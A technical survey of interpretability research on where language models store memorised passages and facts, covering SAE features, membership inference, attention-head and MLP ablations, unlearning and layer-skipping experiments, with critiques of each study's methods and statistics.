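Mashnoor and colleagues write that roughly 60% of the memorisation features are in layers 23 to 27. They see this as consistent with earlier findings that deeper layers hold more specific content, which is more prone to memorisation, but their counts support a weaker claim. The last column of this table gives the average size of the change their intervention made to the activation at each layer.

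| Layer | Selected features | Difference from an even 25 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | −8 | 27.5 |
| 19 | 18 | −7 | 22.0 |
| 20 | 32 | +7 | 37.6 |
| 21 | 18 | −7 | 29.0 |
| 22 | 19 | −6 | 30.8 |
| 23 | 31 | +6 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 22 | −3 | 34.9 |
| 25 | 30 | +5 | 38.9 |
| 26 | 33 | +8 | 56.9 |
| 27 | 34 | +9 | 32.4 |
| 28 | 21 | −4 | 41.5 |

Layers 23 to 27 have 150 of the 275 features, or 54.5%. If the features were spread evenly across the eleven layers, these five would have 45.5%, so they have 1.2 times their even share. The five layers with the most features, which include layer 20, have 160, or 58.2%, so no set of five layers reaches 60%.

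A chi-squared test shows whether counts like these could easily come from an even spread. One squares each difference from 25, adds up the squares and divides by 25:

χ² = 478 / 25 = 19.1

With eleven layers there are ten degrees of freedom, and an even spread would give a value above 18.3 only 5% of the time. The counts are just uneven enough to pass this usual threshold. But the test assumes that features are independent, and features that respond to the same piece of code tend to be active together, so the evidence for unevenness is weaker than the test result indicates.

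The formula for selecting features uses the same threshold for all layers, which could favour late layers, as with the cutoff that Chen and colleagues used for facts. The ranking of layers also depends on whether one counts selected features or measures the change in activation. Layer 23 has 31 selected features but the smallest change in activation, while layer 28 has only 21 but the second-largest change.

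The more serious limit is that the researchers searched only 11 of the model's 32 layers (they give the total as 28). They have no results for layers 0 to 17, so they cannot show that memorised designs are mainly in late layers. The features they found may also come from earlier layers. The paper describes the SAEs' input both as the residual stream and as the input to the MLP layers, and either would carry information from earlier layers.

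The busiest layers also varied with the type of circuit. They were layers 23 to 26 for combinational logic, whose output depends only on its current input, and layers 20 to 24 for sequential circuits such as counters, whose output also depends on earlier inputs. For routing circuits, they were layers 25 to 27. A single count for all designs therefore depends partly on which circuits are in the sample.

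### Exposure or content

The selection compares modules in the training set with held-out modules, but the two groups may also differ in content. The modules marked proprietary include cryptographic cores and specialised accelerators. If the held-out group has fewer of these, a feature that responds to any cryptographic code will have a large Δ even if the model has memorised nothing.

Mashnoor and colleagues show four features at layer 20 that were strongly active on training modules and close to zero on held-out ones. A feature that reflects memorisation would show this pattern, but so would a feature that responds to cryptography.

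The other 1,700 training modules could help to tell these apart, since the model also saw them in fine-tuning. A feature that marks exposure should be active on them too, whereas a feature for cryptographic code should be mostly inactive. Both groups could also be run through Llama as it was before fine-tuning. If a feature already distinguishes them there, fine-tuning did not create the difference. The cleanest design would be to split one pool of similar modules at random and train on one half.

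### What suppression did to the code

With 30 features suppressed on counters and shifters, the generated code stayed more than 0.9 similar to the original design until α reached 0.6. Similarity then fell gradually to 0.4 at an α of 1.4. When α is above 1, however, the formula reverses a feature's sign instead of just removing the feature. At 1.4, a feature with strength 10 ends up at −4, a value that the SAE's encoder never produces.

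The paper's headline result, a reduction in similarity of up to 80%, depends mostly on such reversals. Of the seven settings listed with a reduction of 80% or more, six had α above 1. In six of the seven, code quality scored 6.1 or less out of 10, compared with an average of 7.4 for the fine-tuned model without suppression.

Suppressing more features did not always change the output more. On sequential circuits with α at 0.9, suppressing 20 features changed the output by 80%, but suppressing 200 changed it by only 50%. If the 20 features stored the memorised designs, suppressing them along with 180 others should have changed the output at least as much. The researchers tested randomly selected samples, so the two settings may have involved different designs. In that case, the results are too noisy to show how many features matter.

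They report no test with random features. Given the results of Suri and colleagues, suppressing random features this strongly would probably reduce similarity too, so only the size of the difference between the two reductions could show that the selected features are special.

Mashnoor and colleagues' result on transfer makes this gap more important. Features selected on combinational logic kept 85% of their effect on sequential circuits and 78% on arithmetic units. They take this to mean that the features capture general patterns of memorisation. But if the features stored particular designs, they should have little effect on other designs. A general disturbance of the model's ability to write hardware code would transfer well.

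Suppression also had a cost:

| Model | Functionally correct code | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24% | 6.40 |
| Fine-tuned | 42% | 7.37 |
| Fine-tuned, with suppression | 36% | 6.75 |

The fall from 42% to 36% reverses a third of the improvement in correctness from fine-tuning, and nearly two thirds of the improvement in quality. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a model that recites a working design produces correct code. But the loss could equally come from damage to skills unrelated to memorisation, and the averages are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

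It is also unclear whether the intervention keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. In one passage, the decoded features replace the original activation, which discards the error. In another, the researchers combine the modified signal with the original activation, which would keep it. If they discarded the error, part of the fall in similarity may come from the SAE's poor reconstruction rather than the selected features, and the sizes of change in the table above would also include the error.

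Even suppression that works perfectly may leave the memorised content in the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left its understanding of French intact. Similarly, a model that no longer writes out a design may still have it memorised. Other researchers have tried to remove recited passages from the weights instead.

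### Detecting training data without recitation

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given document was in a model's training data without asking the model to recite it. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no classification, in which a function scores each document and the tester answers "member" if the score reaches a threshold.

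Most scores use the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's tokens. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they have trained on, but they also have a low loss on text that is simply easy. Testers can correct for this with a reference model that has not seen the document:

score(x) = loss of reference model on x − loss of tested model on x

Suppose a fine-tuned model has a loss of 2.1 on a document. If its loss was 2.6 before fine-tuning, the score is 0.5, and the document may well have been in the fine-tuning data. If the earlier loss was 2.2, the score is only 0.1, and the document was probably easy to predict all along.

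Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Such tests can be used to find out whether a company trained its model on copyrighted books. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note growing concerns about how reliable the tests are under realistic conditions. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves avoid one difficulty, because they know exactly which documents they used. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, used this to produce as many labelled examples as they wanted. They trained a classifier only on transformers, using statistics of the model's predictions for each token, and found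 a signature of memorisation detectable across different families of architecture. They argue that these families have nothing in common except the way they are trained, so the signature can't depend on a component that only transformers have.

### Traces in the reconstruction error

The same test can show whether SAE features preserve evidence that a model has trained on a document. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) describes separate membership detectors trained on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and on the reconstruction error e, which the paper calls the residual (not to be confused with the residual stream).

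In controlled experiments on Pythia models, replacing the activation with its SAE reconstruction, ĥ, weakened detection, and detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error, e. Detectors also did better on e than on ĥ in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered six architecture families.

A detector could succeed merely because the trained documents are longer or use different words, or because the SAE makes larger errors on them, in which case the length of e alone might identify them. The researchers checked for differences in vector length, text length and vocabulary, and none of these explained the pattern. The pattern also disappeared when they shuffled the labels, so it was not an accident of the method.

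This may seem surprising, since e is supposed to be what is left over after the SAE has found the meaningful directions. But the way SAEs learn makes it likely that faint traces end up there. Take an SAE with the sparsity penalty λ, and suppose an activation has a component of size s along some feature's direction, with no overlap between that feature and the others. If the SAE gives the feature strength f, this component adds

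(s − f)² + λf

to the loss. The loss is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 1, the best strength for a component of size 10 is 9.5. A component of size 0.4 gets no feature at all and stays entirely in e. TopK SAEs leave weak components out too.

Rarity has a similar effect. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that SAEs reconstruct common short sequences of words with less error, and with fewer active features, than rare ones. Common sequences dominate an SAE's loss because they appear so often in its training data. Wording peculiar to one document contributes almost nothing to the loss, so the SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for it. An SAE trained before the model was fine-tuned also cannot have learned directions that fine-tuning added.

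Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give some reason to doubt that a larger SAE, or a second one trained on the errors of the first, would fix the reconstruction error. They studied the part of the error that a linear map cannot predict from the activation. It contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn than the predictable part does, and SAEs trained on it do worse. It still accounts for a proportional share of the rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

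### A probe that found nothing

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a layer-by-layer search for membership that found no trace of it in the activations. The experiment used probes on a model's residual stream before and after fine-tuning on mathematical text. Before fine-tuning, when there was nothing to detect, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers. After fine-tuning it ranged from 0.30 to 0.55, which is no clear improvement. A test based on the loss reached 0.61 on the fine-tuned model.

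The probe scored as low as 0.29 when there was nothing to detect, which suggests that the samples were too small or too different from one another for this kind of probe. The researchers draw a similar conclusion about sample size. They prefer measures for individual tokens, which did show changes specific to the training documents at late layers.

The design of the probes is another possible explanation. Before training them, the researchers reduced each activation to the 30 directions along which activations vary most. If traces of a document are faint, as the results on SAE errors suggest, this step may discard them. An SAE works very differently from this reduction, but both tend to keep whatever makes up most of the activation. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment tested it and the two used different models and data.

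### Maps drawn from features alone

Counting memorisation features at each layer, as Mashnoor and colleagues did, measures only what the SAEs capture. Suppose two layers contain equally strong evidence about the training data, but the SAE at layer 12 captures 60% of it and the SAE at layer 20 captures 20%. Layer 12 will then seem to contain three times as much evidence as layer 20, though the entire difference comes from the SAEs.

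*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses SAE features to study how models choose a language, states the limit in general terms. Manipulating features cannot reach the error, so the SAE's fidelity bounds what such an analysis can establish:

fidelity = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

Fidelity can be lower than the usual scores suggest. If the error has 20% of the activation's squared length, its length is √0.2, or about 45%, of the activation's, so the fidelity is only about 55%. Even high fidelity does not ensure that memorised text is captured well, since a short error vector can still contain most of the evidence about one document.

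The detectors show that an observer can read membership from the error e, but not that the model uses e when it recites. A document can also leave a detectable trace even if the model cannot reproduce any of it. To test whether e matters for recitation, researchers could take passages that the model recites, remove ĥ's memorisation features and e separately, and compare the effect of each removal with that of a random change of the same size.

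They could map where the traces are by training detectors on h, ĥ and e at every layer, including the early ones. If the detectors on h do equally well at two layers but those on ĥ do not, the difference lies in the SAEs. A peak in h itself would be better evidence that the layers differ, although the residual stream could have carried the trace there from an earlier layer.

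## Recited passages traced to weights and attention heads

Experiments that change the model's own weights, attention heads or layers need no SAE, so reconstruction error does not affect them. Their results on recited passages seem to conflict. Some suggest that the MLP layers learn the passages, while others show that removing a single attention head stops nearly all recitation.

### A head for rare words

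Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They collected 442 passages that the model recites exactly for 50 tokens after a 50-token prefix, and 12,422 that it gets wrong within about ten tokens. For each weight they computed the gradient, which measures how fast the loss on the continuation changes as that weight changes. Many layers and components had sizeable gradients, but the gradients for recited passages were more concentrated in the lower layers.

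Head 2 of layer 1 stood out. It attends mostly to the rarest words in the prefix, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and a word's frequency rank. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use that to look up the rest of it. In one passage, replacing the word "email", some 20 tokens before the continuation, cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5.

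They then fine-tuned the model to stop reciting, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights, while changing a random 0.1% did not. But a large gradient shows where a small change has the most effect, which may not be where the passage is stored. Activation patching in the same study also pointed to other components.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested how reliable such methods are. They trained 12-layer models on some wrong labels so that only two known layers could learn them, then checked whether each method identified those layers. The layer with the largest gradient was one of the two in just over 60% of cases, and for Pythia the method barely beat guessing. Probes did about as well as gradients. Swapping in layers from a model trained on the correct labels identified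 the right layers almost every time, although the set-up favours that method.

In the main experiment, all layers were trainable. The models memorised wrong labels given to 15% of the training examples in 12 classification tasks. Replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of this memorisation. For the two tasks described in detail, undoing all of it required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more on average, but the pattern varied by task. Memorisation therefore looks spread across layers here, even though a label, unlike a recited passage, is a single output.

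Nobody knows in advance which weights hold a passage learned in ordinary training. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) therefore wrote new information into a small, known set of weights and tested whether localisation methods could find those weights. In a second test, they switched off the neurons a method picked and measured how much of a memorised passage the model lost. Suri and colleagues note in their summary of the results that this often damaged other memorised passages too, so the neurons were not specific to one passage.

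### Passages planted during training

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training two copies of each Pythia model they studied on the same data, except that they inserted new passages into the data for one copy. The other copy shows what the model would have predicted without seeing those passages.

In Pythia 160M, the copy trained without the passages also predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly, so these tokens required no memorisation. The researchers also overwrote the residual stream at individual prefix tokens with activations from unrelated text. The model still produced many of the recited tokens whichever layer and position they overwrote, so no single representation of the prefix determined the whole passage. These tokens often depended on nearby words instead, as a closing bracket depends on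 the opening one.

Huang and colleagues next copied activations from the model that had seen the passages into the one that had not. This could produce the next memorised token or two, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, the second model's own weights could supply more than half of what was needed to turn the copied input into the right token. The figure was only about 30% for the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, which they consider likely places for memorised information. This agrees with the emphasis on lower layers in GPT-Neo.

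They also tested whether unlearning methods remove a passage or only block one way of reaching it. After applying three methods to GPT-Neo 125M, they prompted it with the original prefix, prefixes that began or ended at a different point, and prefixes with a word swapped for a similar one. The table gives the average length of the longest exact match, out of 50 tokens.

| Unlearning method | Original prefix | Shifted prefix | Reworded prefix |
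|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage, all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training against the passage, 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The last two columns record the best result over many prompts, which favours longer matches. Still, a model is unlikely to produce 50 exact tokens by chance, and with the first two methods the share of passages it could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. Stoehr and colleagues' method, in the second row, stopped the model from reciting after a particular prefix but often left the passage in the network. Removing neurons prevented recitation more reliably but often left the model repeating itself.

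### Sixteen thousand weights

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the weights that training had used to memorise passages. Each training update moves the weights, and the effect of one part of an update on the loss for a passage x is

influence = −‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the path of the update, and u is the part of the update that comes from one training text. A negative influence means that the text lowered the loss on x. The expression is a sum over individual weights, so researchers can divide the influence among weights or layers.

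The team applied this to Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they simulated an update with the passages inserted into the batch, rather than reconstructing the actual updates. Their sample had 64 passages from Pythia's list of memorised text and 64 that the model does not recite. Half of the passages from the list occurred more than five times in the training data. They counted a passage as recited if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prefix.

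Memorised passages caused updates that aligned unusually closely with the passages' own gradients. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent passages, about 0.25 for rarer ones and about 0.18 for the rest. This alignment was strongest in the lower layers and in the MLP layers. For frequent passages, other training data repeatedly changed the weights of layers 0 to 3 in ways that made the model partly forget these passages, so it had to relearn them. Eichin and colleagues think this is why such passages need many repetitions.

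Researchers tested the weights directly by adding up each weight's influence over 64 memorised passages and setting the most influential weights to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing about 16,000 of the 800 million weights outside the embeddings (0.002%) was enough to stop exact recitation. The loss on 64 other passages rose by less than 0.1, so the model still worked.

Most of these weights were in attention layers, so the researchers tried zeroing whole heads, one at a time. Without head 0 of layer 0, Pythia 1B recited only 6 of the 64 passages. Even with every head intact, though, the model failed on 10% to 20% of passages from the list in the team's set-up. Zeroing a head is also much less selective, since one head in this model has about two million weights. It raised the loss on the other passages by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.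 Eichin and colleagues suspect that larger models have several copies of the mechanism.

### One broken link

These results do not show that the passages are stored in the 16,000 weights. The ranking adds up each weight's influence over all 64 passages, which favours weights that many passages share. A weight with an influence of 10 on one passage and none on the others scores 10, while a weight with an influence of 1 on every passage scores 64. Weights that help the model recite anything would therefore tend to rank above weights that hold the wording of one passage.

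In exact recitation, each token also helps to prompt the next. Suppose that removing the head makes the model miss only 7% of tokens when given the correct preceding text. If the misses are independent, the chance of 32 correct tokens in a row is 0.93³², or about 10%, and the model will recite about 6 of 64 passages. That matches the result for head 0, so the model could have lost nearly all its recitations while still predicting 93% of the tokens correctly.

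After a wrong token, the model continues from a text that it has not memorised. In GPT-Neo, these continuations were mostly still sensible. It is fairer to measure what an ablation removes by supplying the correct text up to each token and counting how often the model predicts the next one. Eichin and colleagues included this measure in their procedure, but they based their main claim on complete recitations.

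*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* suggests that some components of GPT-Neo 125M trigger a recitation and others maintain it. A trigger could be necessary without containing any of the wording, just as a component could be needed to access a fact without storing it.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) selects directions in weight space to remove by how sharply the loss curves upwards when the weights move along them. Directions with high curvature support structure that many inputs share, while those with low curvature mostly serve recitation and other brittle behaviour. Removing low-curvature directions strongly suppressed recitation and left the model coherent. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts without a source text, but largely spared logical reasoning. Recited passages and facts therefore seem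 to rely on some of the same directions, which need not lie in any particular layer.

### Which heads matter, and in which models

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed hundreds of heads at once. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training did not involve memorised passages. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of heads at random. In the table, "chosen" heads are those the switches turned off, and perplexity is measured on WikiText (lower is better).

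| Model | Heads removed | Recited before | Recited after, chosen / random | Perplexity before | Perplexity after, chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 / 330 | 10.1 | 9.2 / 146.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 / 4,326 | 7.6 | 7.3 / 18.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 / 4,751 | 6.9 | 6.7 / 17.2 |

They repeated the experiment with a different benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. This time they turned off a different, smaller set of heads, and recitation still fell by 64% to 80%. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention layers. Removing random heads reduced recitation by similar amounts, which supports this. However, the counts from random removals for GPT-2 XL are identical in the two experiments, even though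 one removed 729 heads and the other 558, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

The researchers measured the low perplexity after pruning on the kind of text for which they had chosen the heads, so the result may not hold for other text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) report in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* that about three quarters of memorised text in Pythia is code or similarly structured material. A model pruned for Wikipedia prose may have become worse at code in general.

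One measurement counts against this explanation. In Pythia 2.8B, the gap between the two highest logits fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other passages from the training data. However, the gap measures confidence, not accuracy, and the other passages were harder to predict from the start. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call for a comparison with equally predictable text that the model has not memorised.

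Chen, Han and Miyao compared 20 models from six families, most with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and had the model recite the passage again. For each passage, they listed the 20% of heads that mattered most. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on either. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%.

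| Model | Two passages from the same domain | Two different domains | Heads on the list for over 90% of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58% | 46% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 70% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0.14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.4% |

In the larger Pythia models, reciting passages from different domains (types of text, such as code or legal documents) depends on largely different heads, with an overlap not far above chance. The drop in overlap between 1B and 2.8B fits Eichin and colleagues' finding that removing one head stops most recitation only in models up to 1B. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, compared with 1,024 in the 2.8B model, so each of its heads may serve more functions.

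The layers containing heads shared by many domains also differed between model families. In Pythia 12B, these heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and became steadily rarer after that. OLMo 2 13B had more of them in later layers as well. Models of different sizes within a family had similar profiles. Profiles differed more between families, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed most from the rest. The families differ in training data, architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot show which of these is responsible. A claim that recitation depends on a certain depth may therefore hold for Pythia but not for OLMo.

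The method always selects the top 20% of heads, even if few of them matter. The printed formula for importance counts the tokens that still match after a head is removed, which would give the least important heads the highest scores. The researchers presumably reversed it in their calculations.

### Memorised benchmark answers

Models can also memorise answers to test questions. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on some benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewards it at random or for wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that the model had seen these questions in its original training and that the extra training makes it retrieve the memorised answers. They think layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and layers 21 and 22 adapt the result for later layers.

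They tested this by combining the model's MLP weights from before and after the extra training. The table shows accuracy on the MinervaMath benchmark questions that they identified as memorised.

| Layers with weights from after the extra training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 88% |
| All except 18–20 | 72% |
| All except 21–22 | 78% |
| Only 18–22 | 46% |
| Only 18–20 | 42% |
| Only 21–22 | 32% |
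| None | 50% |

Neither group of layers is sufficient alone. Yan and colleagues describe the two groups as working together in a circuit, but even together they give 46% accuracy, below the model's 50% before the extra training. Either the improvement also needs changes in other layers, or combining weights from two models itself does some damage. On a second benchmark, MATH-500, restoring the old weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy only from 98% to 86%, and the researchers call the shortcut "partially distributed".

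The experiment also provides little evidence about where the answers are stored. If the model memorised them in its original training, they were in the weights before reinforcement learning began. Restoring the old weights in some layers removes what reinforcement learning added there, but not the original memory. The test can show which changes help the model retrieve an answer, but those changes could be far from the weights that store it.

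### Frozen attention and missing attention

Yan and colleagues found that copying MLP activations between the two versions of Qwen restored more accuracy than copying attention activations. This seems to conflict with the finding about the single head in Pythia 1B. Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the MLP layers matter most for learning a passage. They trained three versions of Pythia 160M on planted passages, updating all the weights in one, only the MLP weights in another, and only the attention weights in the third.

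When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 training examples, neither restricted version could memorise it. When it appeared once in every 10,000, the version with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the unrestricted version. Huang and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers are strictly necessary and that the model can mostly reuse attention patterns it has learned from other text. The MLP layers in this model have about twice as many weights as the attention layers (35% of the total compared with 17%), which may explain part of the difference.

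The two findings are compatible because freezing a head and removing it are different interventions. A frozen head cannot learn anything about the passage, but it still carries information from the prefix to later positions, which a head set to zero cannot do. If the MLP layers learn most of the wording and attention supplies the context they need, a model could memorise a passage with frozen attention and still fail to recite it once a head is removed. Eichin and colleagues found this pattern within the same models, where the learning signal was strongest in the MLP layers but most of the weights they removed to stop recitation were in attention.

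Attention probably learns something about the passages too. Frozen attention was not enough when passages were rarer, and in Pythia 1B the attention weights were more closely aligned with memorised passages than with others. The answer also depends on which parts of the model a study examines. For example, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) analyses only attention weights, because attention links the prefix to its continuation. It therefore cannot show how much the MLP layers contribute.

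A direct test would be to train a model to recite passages while keeping the weights of its attention heads frozen, then remove the heads one at a time. The heads could not contain any of the wording, because their weights would not have changed during that training. If removing a head still stopped the model from reciting a passage, that head would be necessary for the recitation without storing any of the passage.

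## Several routes through the layers to the same fact

Removing one head or layer at a time shows what a model needs while the rest of the network is intact, but not how few layers would be enough. Hochman and colleagues studied this for facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue by looking for sets of layers that can process the name with every other layer cut out. If a single layer holds the fact, these sets should be small and all include that layer.

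The study used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, it used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly with a single token.

### Locking a vector and skipping layers

The method has two operations, and both change activations only at the positions of the entity's name. At all other positions, the model runs through its layers as usual.

Locking means taking the name's vector as it leaves some layer and feeding it unchanged into every higher layer. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process the name further in those higher layers. The necessary processing of the name therefore ends at the lowest layer where locking leaves the answer unchanged.

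Skipping tests a chosen set of layers, which Hochman and colleagues call a path. The first layer on the path receives the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. The skipped layers receive activations from a run of the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Attention at the word "is" can read the name's position at every layer, so the model could pick up the answer from the skipped layers if they still contained Merkel's activations. Gates's activations favour "English", so "German" has to come through the path.

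In the example that Hochman and colleagues use to explain the search, locking first works at layer 9. The search then starts at the embeddings and skips as many layers as it can:

1. It feeds the embeddings straight into layer 5. The model answers "English", so this jump is too long.
2. It feeds them into layer 4, and the model answers "German". Layer 4 joins the path.
3. From layer 4, the longest jump that still gives "German" leads to layer 8, which joins the path too.
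4. The search continues until the path reaches layer 9, or until locking the output of its latest layer gives the right answer.

They call the result a minimal path, meaning that the model no longer gives the answer if any layer is removed from the path. A shorter path may exist, because a search that always takes the longest jump can miss it.

### Short paths that end early

Hochman and colleagues looked for a second route by repeating the search but letting the path end anywhere up to the last layer. This gave a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table compares these alternative paths with the original, or primary, ones.

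| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Average steps, counting the embeddings as one | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Only 33.1% of Llama's primary paths skip any layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's. The rest of Llama's primary paths are unbroken runs of early layers. Llama's paths use about 88% of the layers up to the point where they end, and Qwen's use about 78%. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen much better than Llama.

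The result that most favours localisation is that the necessary processing of the name ends early. On average, Llama needs only about the first sixth of its layers for this and Qwen about the first quarter, although some facts take until layer 15 or even 20. This narrows the necessary work on the name to a fairly small region, though not to a single layer.

Nearly all primary paths include more than one layer. This is weaker evidence against storage in a single layer than it may seem, because almost all of the names have several tokens. Some early layers must first join tokens such as "Angela" and "Merkel", as in Pythia. A five-layer path could use two layers to join the name, one to store the fact and two to put the result into a usable form.

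### How separate are the alternative paths?

The alternative paths are stronger evidence for redundancy. If the model can answer "German" with Gates's activations in a layer that the primary path needs, that layer is not essential. Hochman and colleagues also joined the early part of a primary path to the later part of the alternative one. At least one such combination worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, and the average number of working combinations was 2.75 and 4.13 respectively. Some layers can therefore replace others, and in some cases a single layer can replace several.

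A path counts as an alternative if it differs at all from the primary one. Alternative paths use deeper layers on average, but the averages do not show how many facts have two paths with no layer in common. If a fact's paths share a layer, that layer could still hold the fact.

The depth of the alternative paths also depends on what the skipped layers receive. In a second version of the search, they received the output of the latest path layer instead of Gates's activations. The average alternative path then ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama, and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The average number of steps barely changed (9.0 instead of 9.5 in Llama, and 10.7 instead of 10.5 in Qwen). Hochman and colleagues suspect that the conflicting signal from Gates forces the model to compute the answer earlier. A search that prefers long jumps will also tend to find deep paths. The number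 of steps is therefore a more robust result than the depth of the paths.

It is also unclear whether the model ever uses these routes without intervention. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper paths may be leftovers from training. But they searched for only two paths per fact, so they may have missed others.

### What a necessary layer contributes

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a distributed way, and they call the view that specific MLP layers hold facts "simplistic and misleading". But they also say that a layer on a path might extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the vector for that extraction, or convert an extracted value into a form the model can use. Only the first of these requires the layer to hold any of the fact.

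A layer can also be necessary because attention at later positions reads the name there. The researchers tested for this by giving a path layer Gates's activations as input but restoring its usual output at the name. If the model still gave the same answer, the layer only had to prepare the vector for the next layer. If it didn't, attention at later positions needed to read Merkel's vector at that layer. At least one layer had to be read in this way in 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 80.6% of its alternative ones. In Qwen the figures were 63.8% and 82.4%. Many deep layers may therefore be on alternative paths because attention reads the name there, whether or not they store anything about Merkel.

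About 15% of paths needed the correct input even at layer 0, where the name's position contains only token embeddings. Later positions were probably reading the name itself at that layer, not a fact the model had already looked up.

Further tests examined the vector that leaves the last layer of the path. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer.

| What the layers receive at the name | Llama, primary / alternative | Qwen, primary / alternative |
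|---|---|---|
| The normal path, then Gates in all layers above it | 0.5% / 5% | 0.6% / 6% |
| Gates up to the end of the path, then the finished vector | 56% / 23% | 44% / 23% |
| The finished vector in path layers and above, Gates in skipped layers | 66% / 52% | 47% / 35% |
| The finished vector in every layer | 63% / 38% | 37% / 21% |

The top row shows that the model almost always needs to read the name above the end of the path. The second row shows that the finished vector is enough by itself for only about half of the facts on primary paths. For the rest, later positions also need something from the name's earlier states. Interference from Gates cannot fully explain the failures, because the model still often fails in the bottom row, which involves no Gates activations. But feeding a finished vector into layer 0 is also unnatural, and this may cause some of the failures in that row.

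### Where the answer itself appears

Locking at layer 5 doesn't show that the name's vector contains "German" by then. The word "is" still passes through all the layers, including their MLPs. The name's vector might only identify Merkel, as an entity neuron does, and the MLP layers at "is" might then look up her mother tongue.

*Back Attention* (2025) describes something similar for prompts in which the relation follows the name. It places knowledge about an entity's general features in layers 7 to 20. Layers 20 to 31 hold the knowledge that combines those features with a relation to give the answer. An intervention at the name alone could miss that later lookup.

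Linear probes give similar evidence. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the answer's first token from the vector at the end of the name. For facts the models could recall, the probes were correct 53% to 55% of the time at the best layer, which was about 75% of the way through each of the three models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is around layer 24, whereas locking usually works by about layer 5. Either the early vector contains the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot decode well, or other positions complete the lookup.

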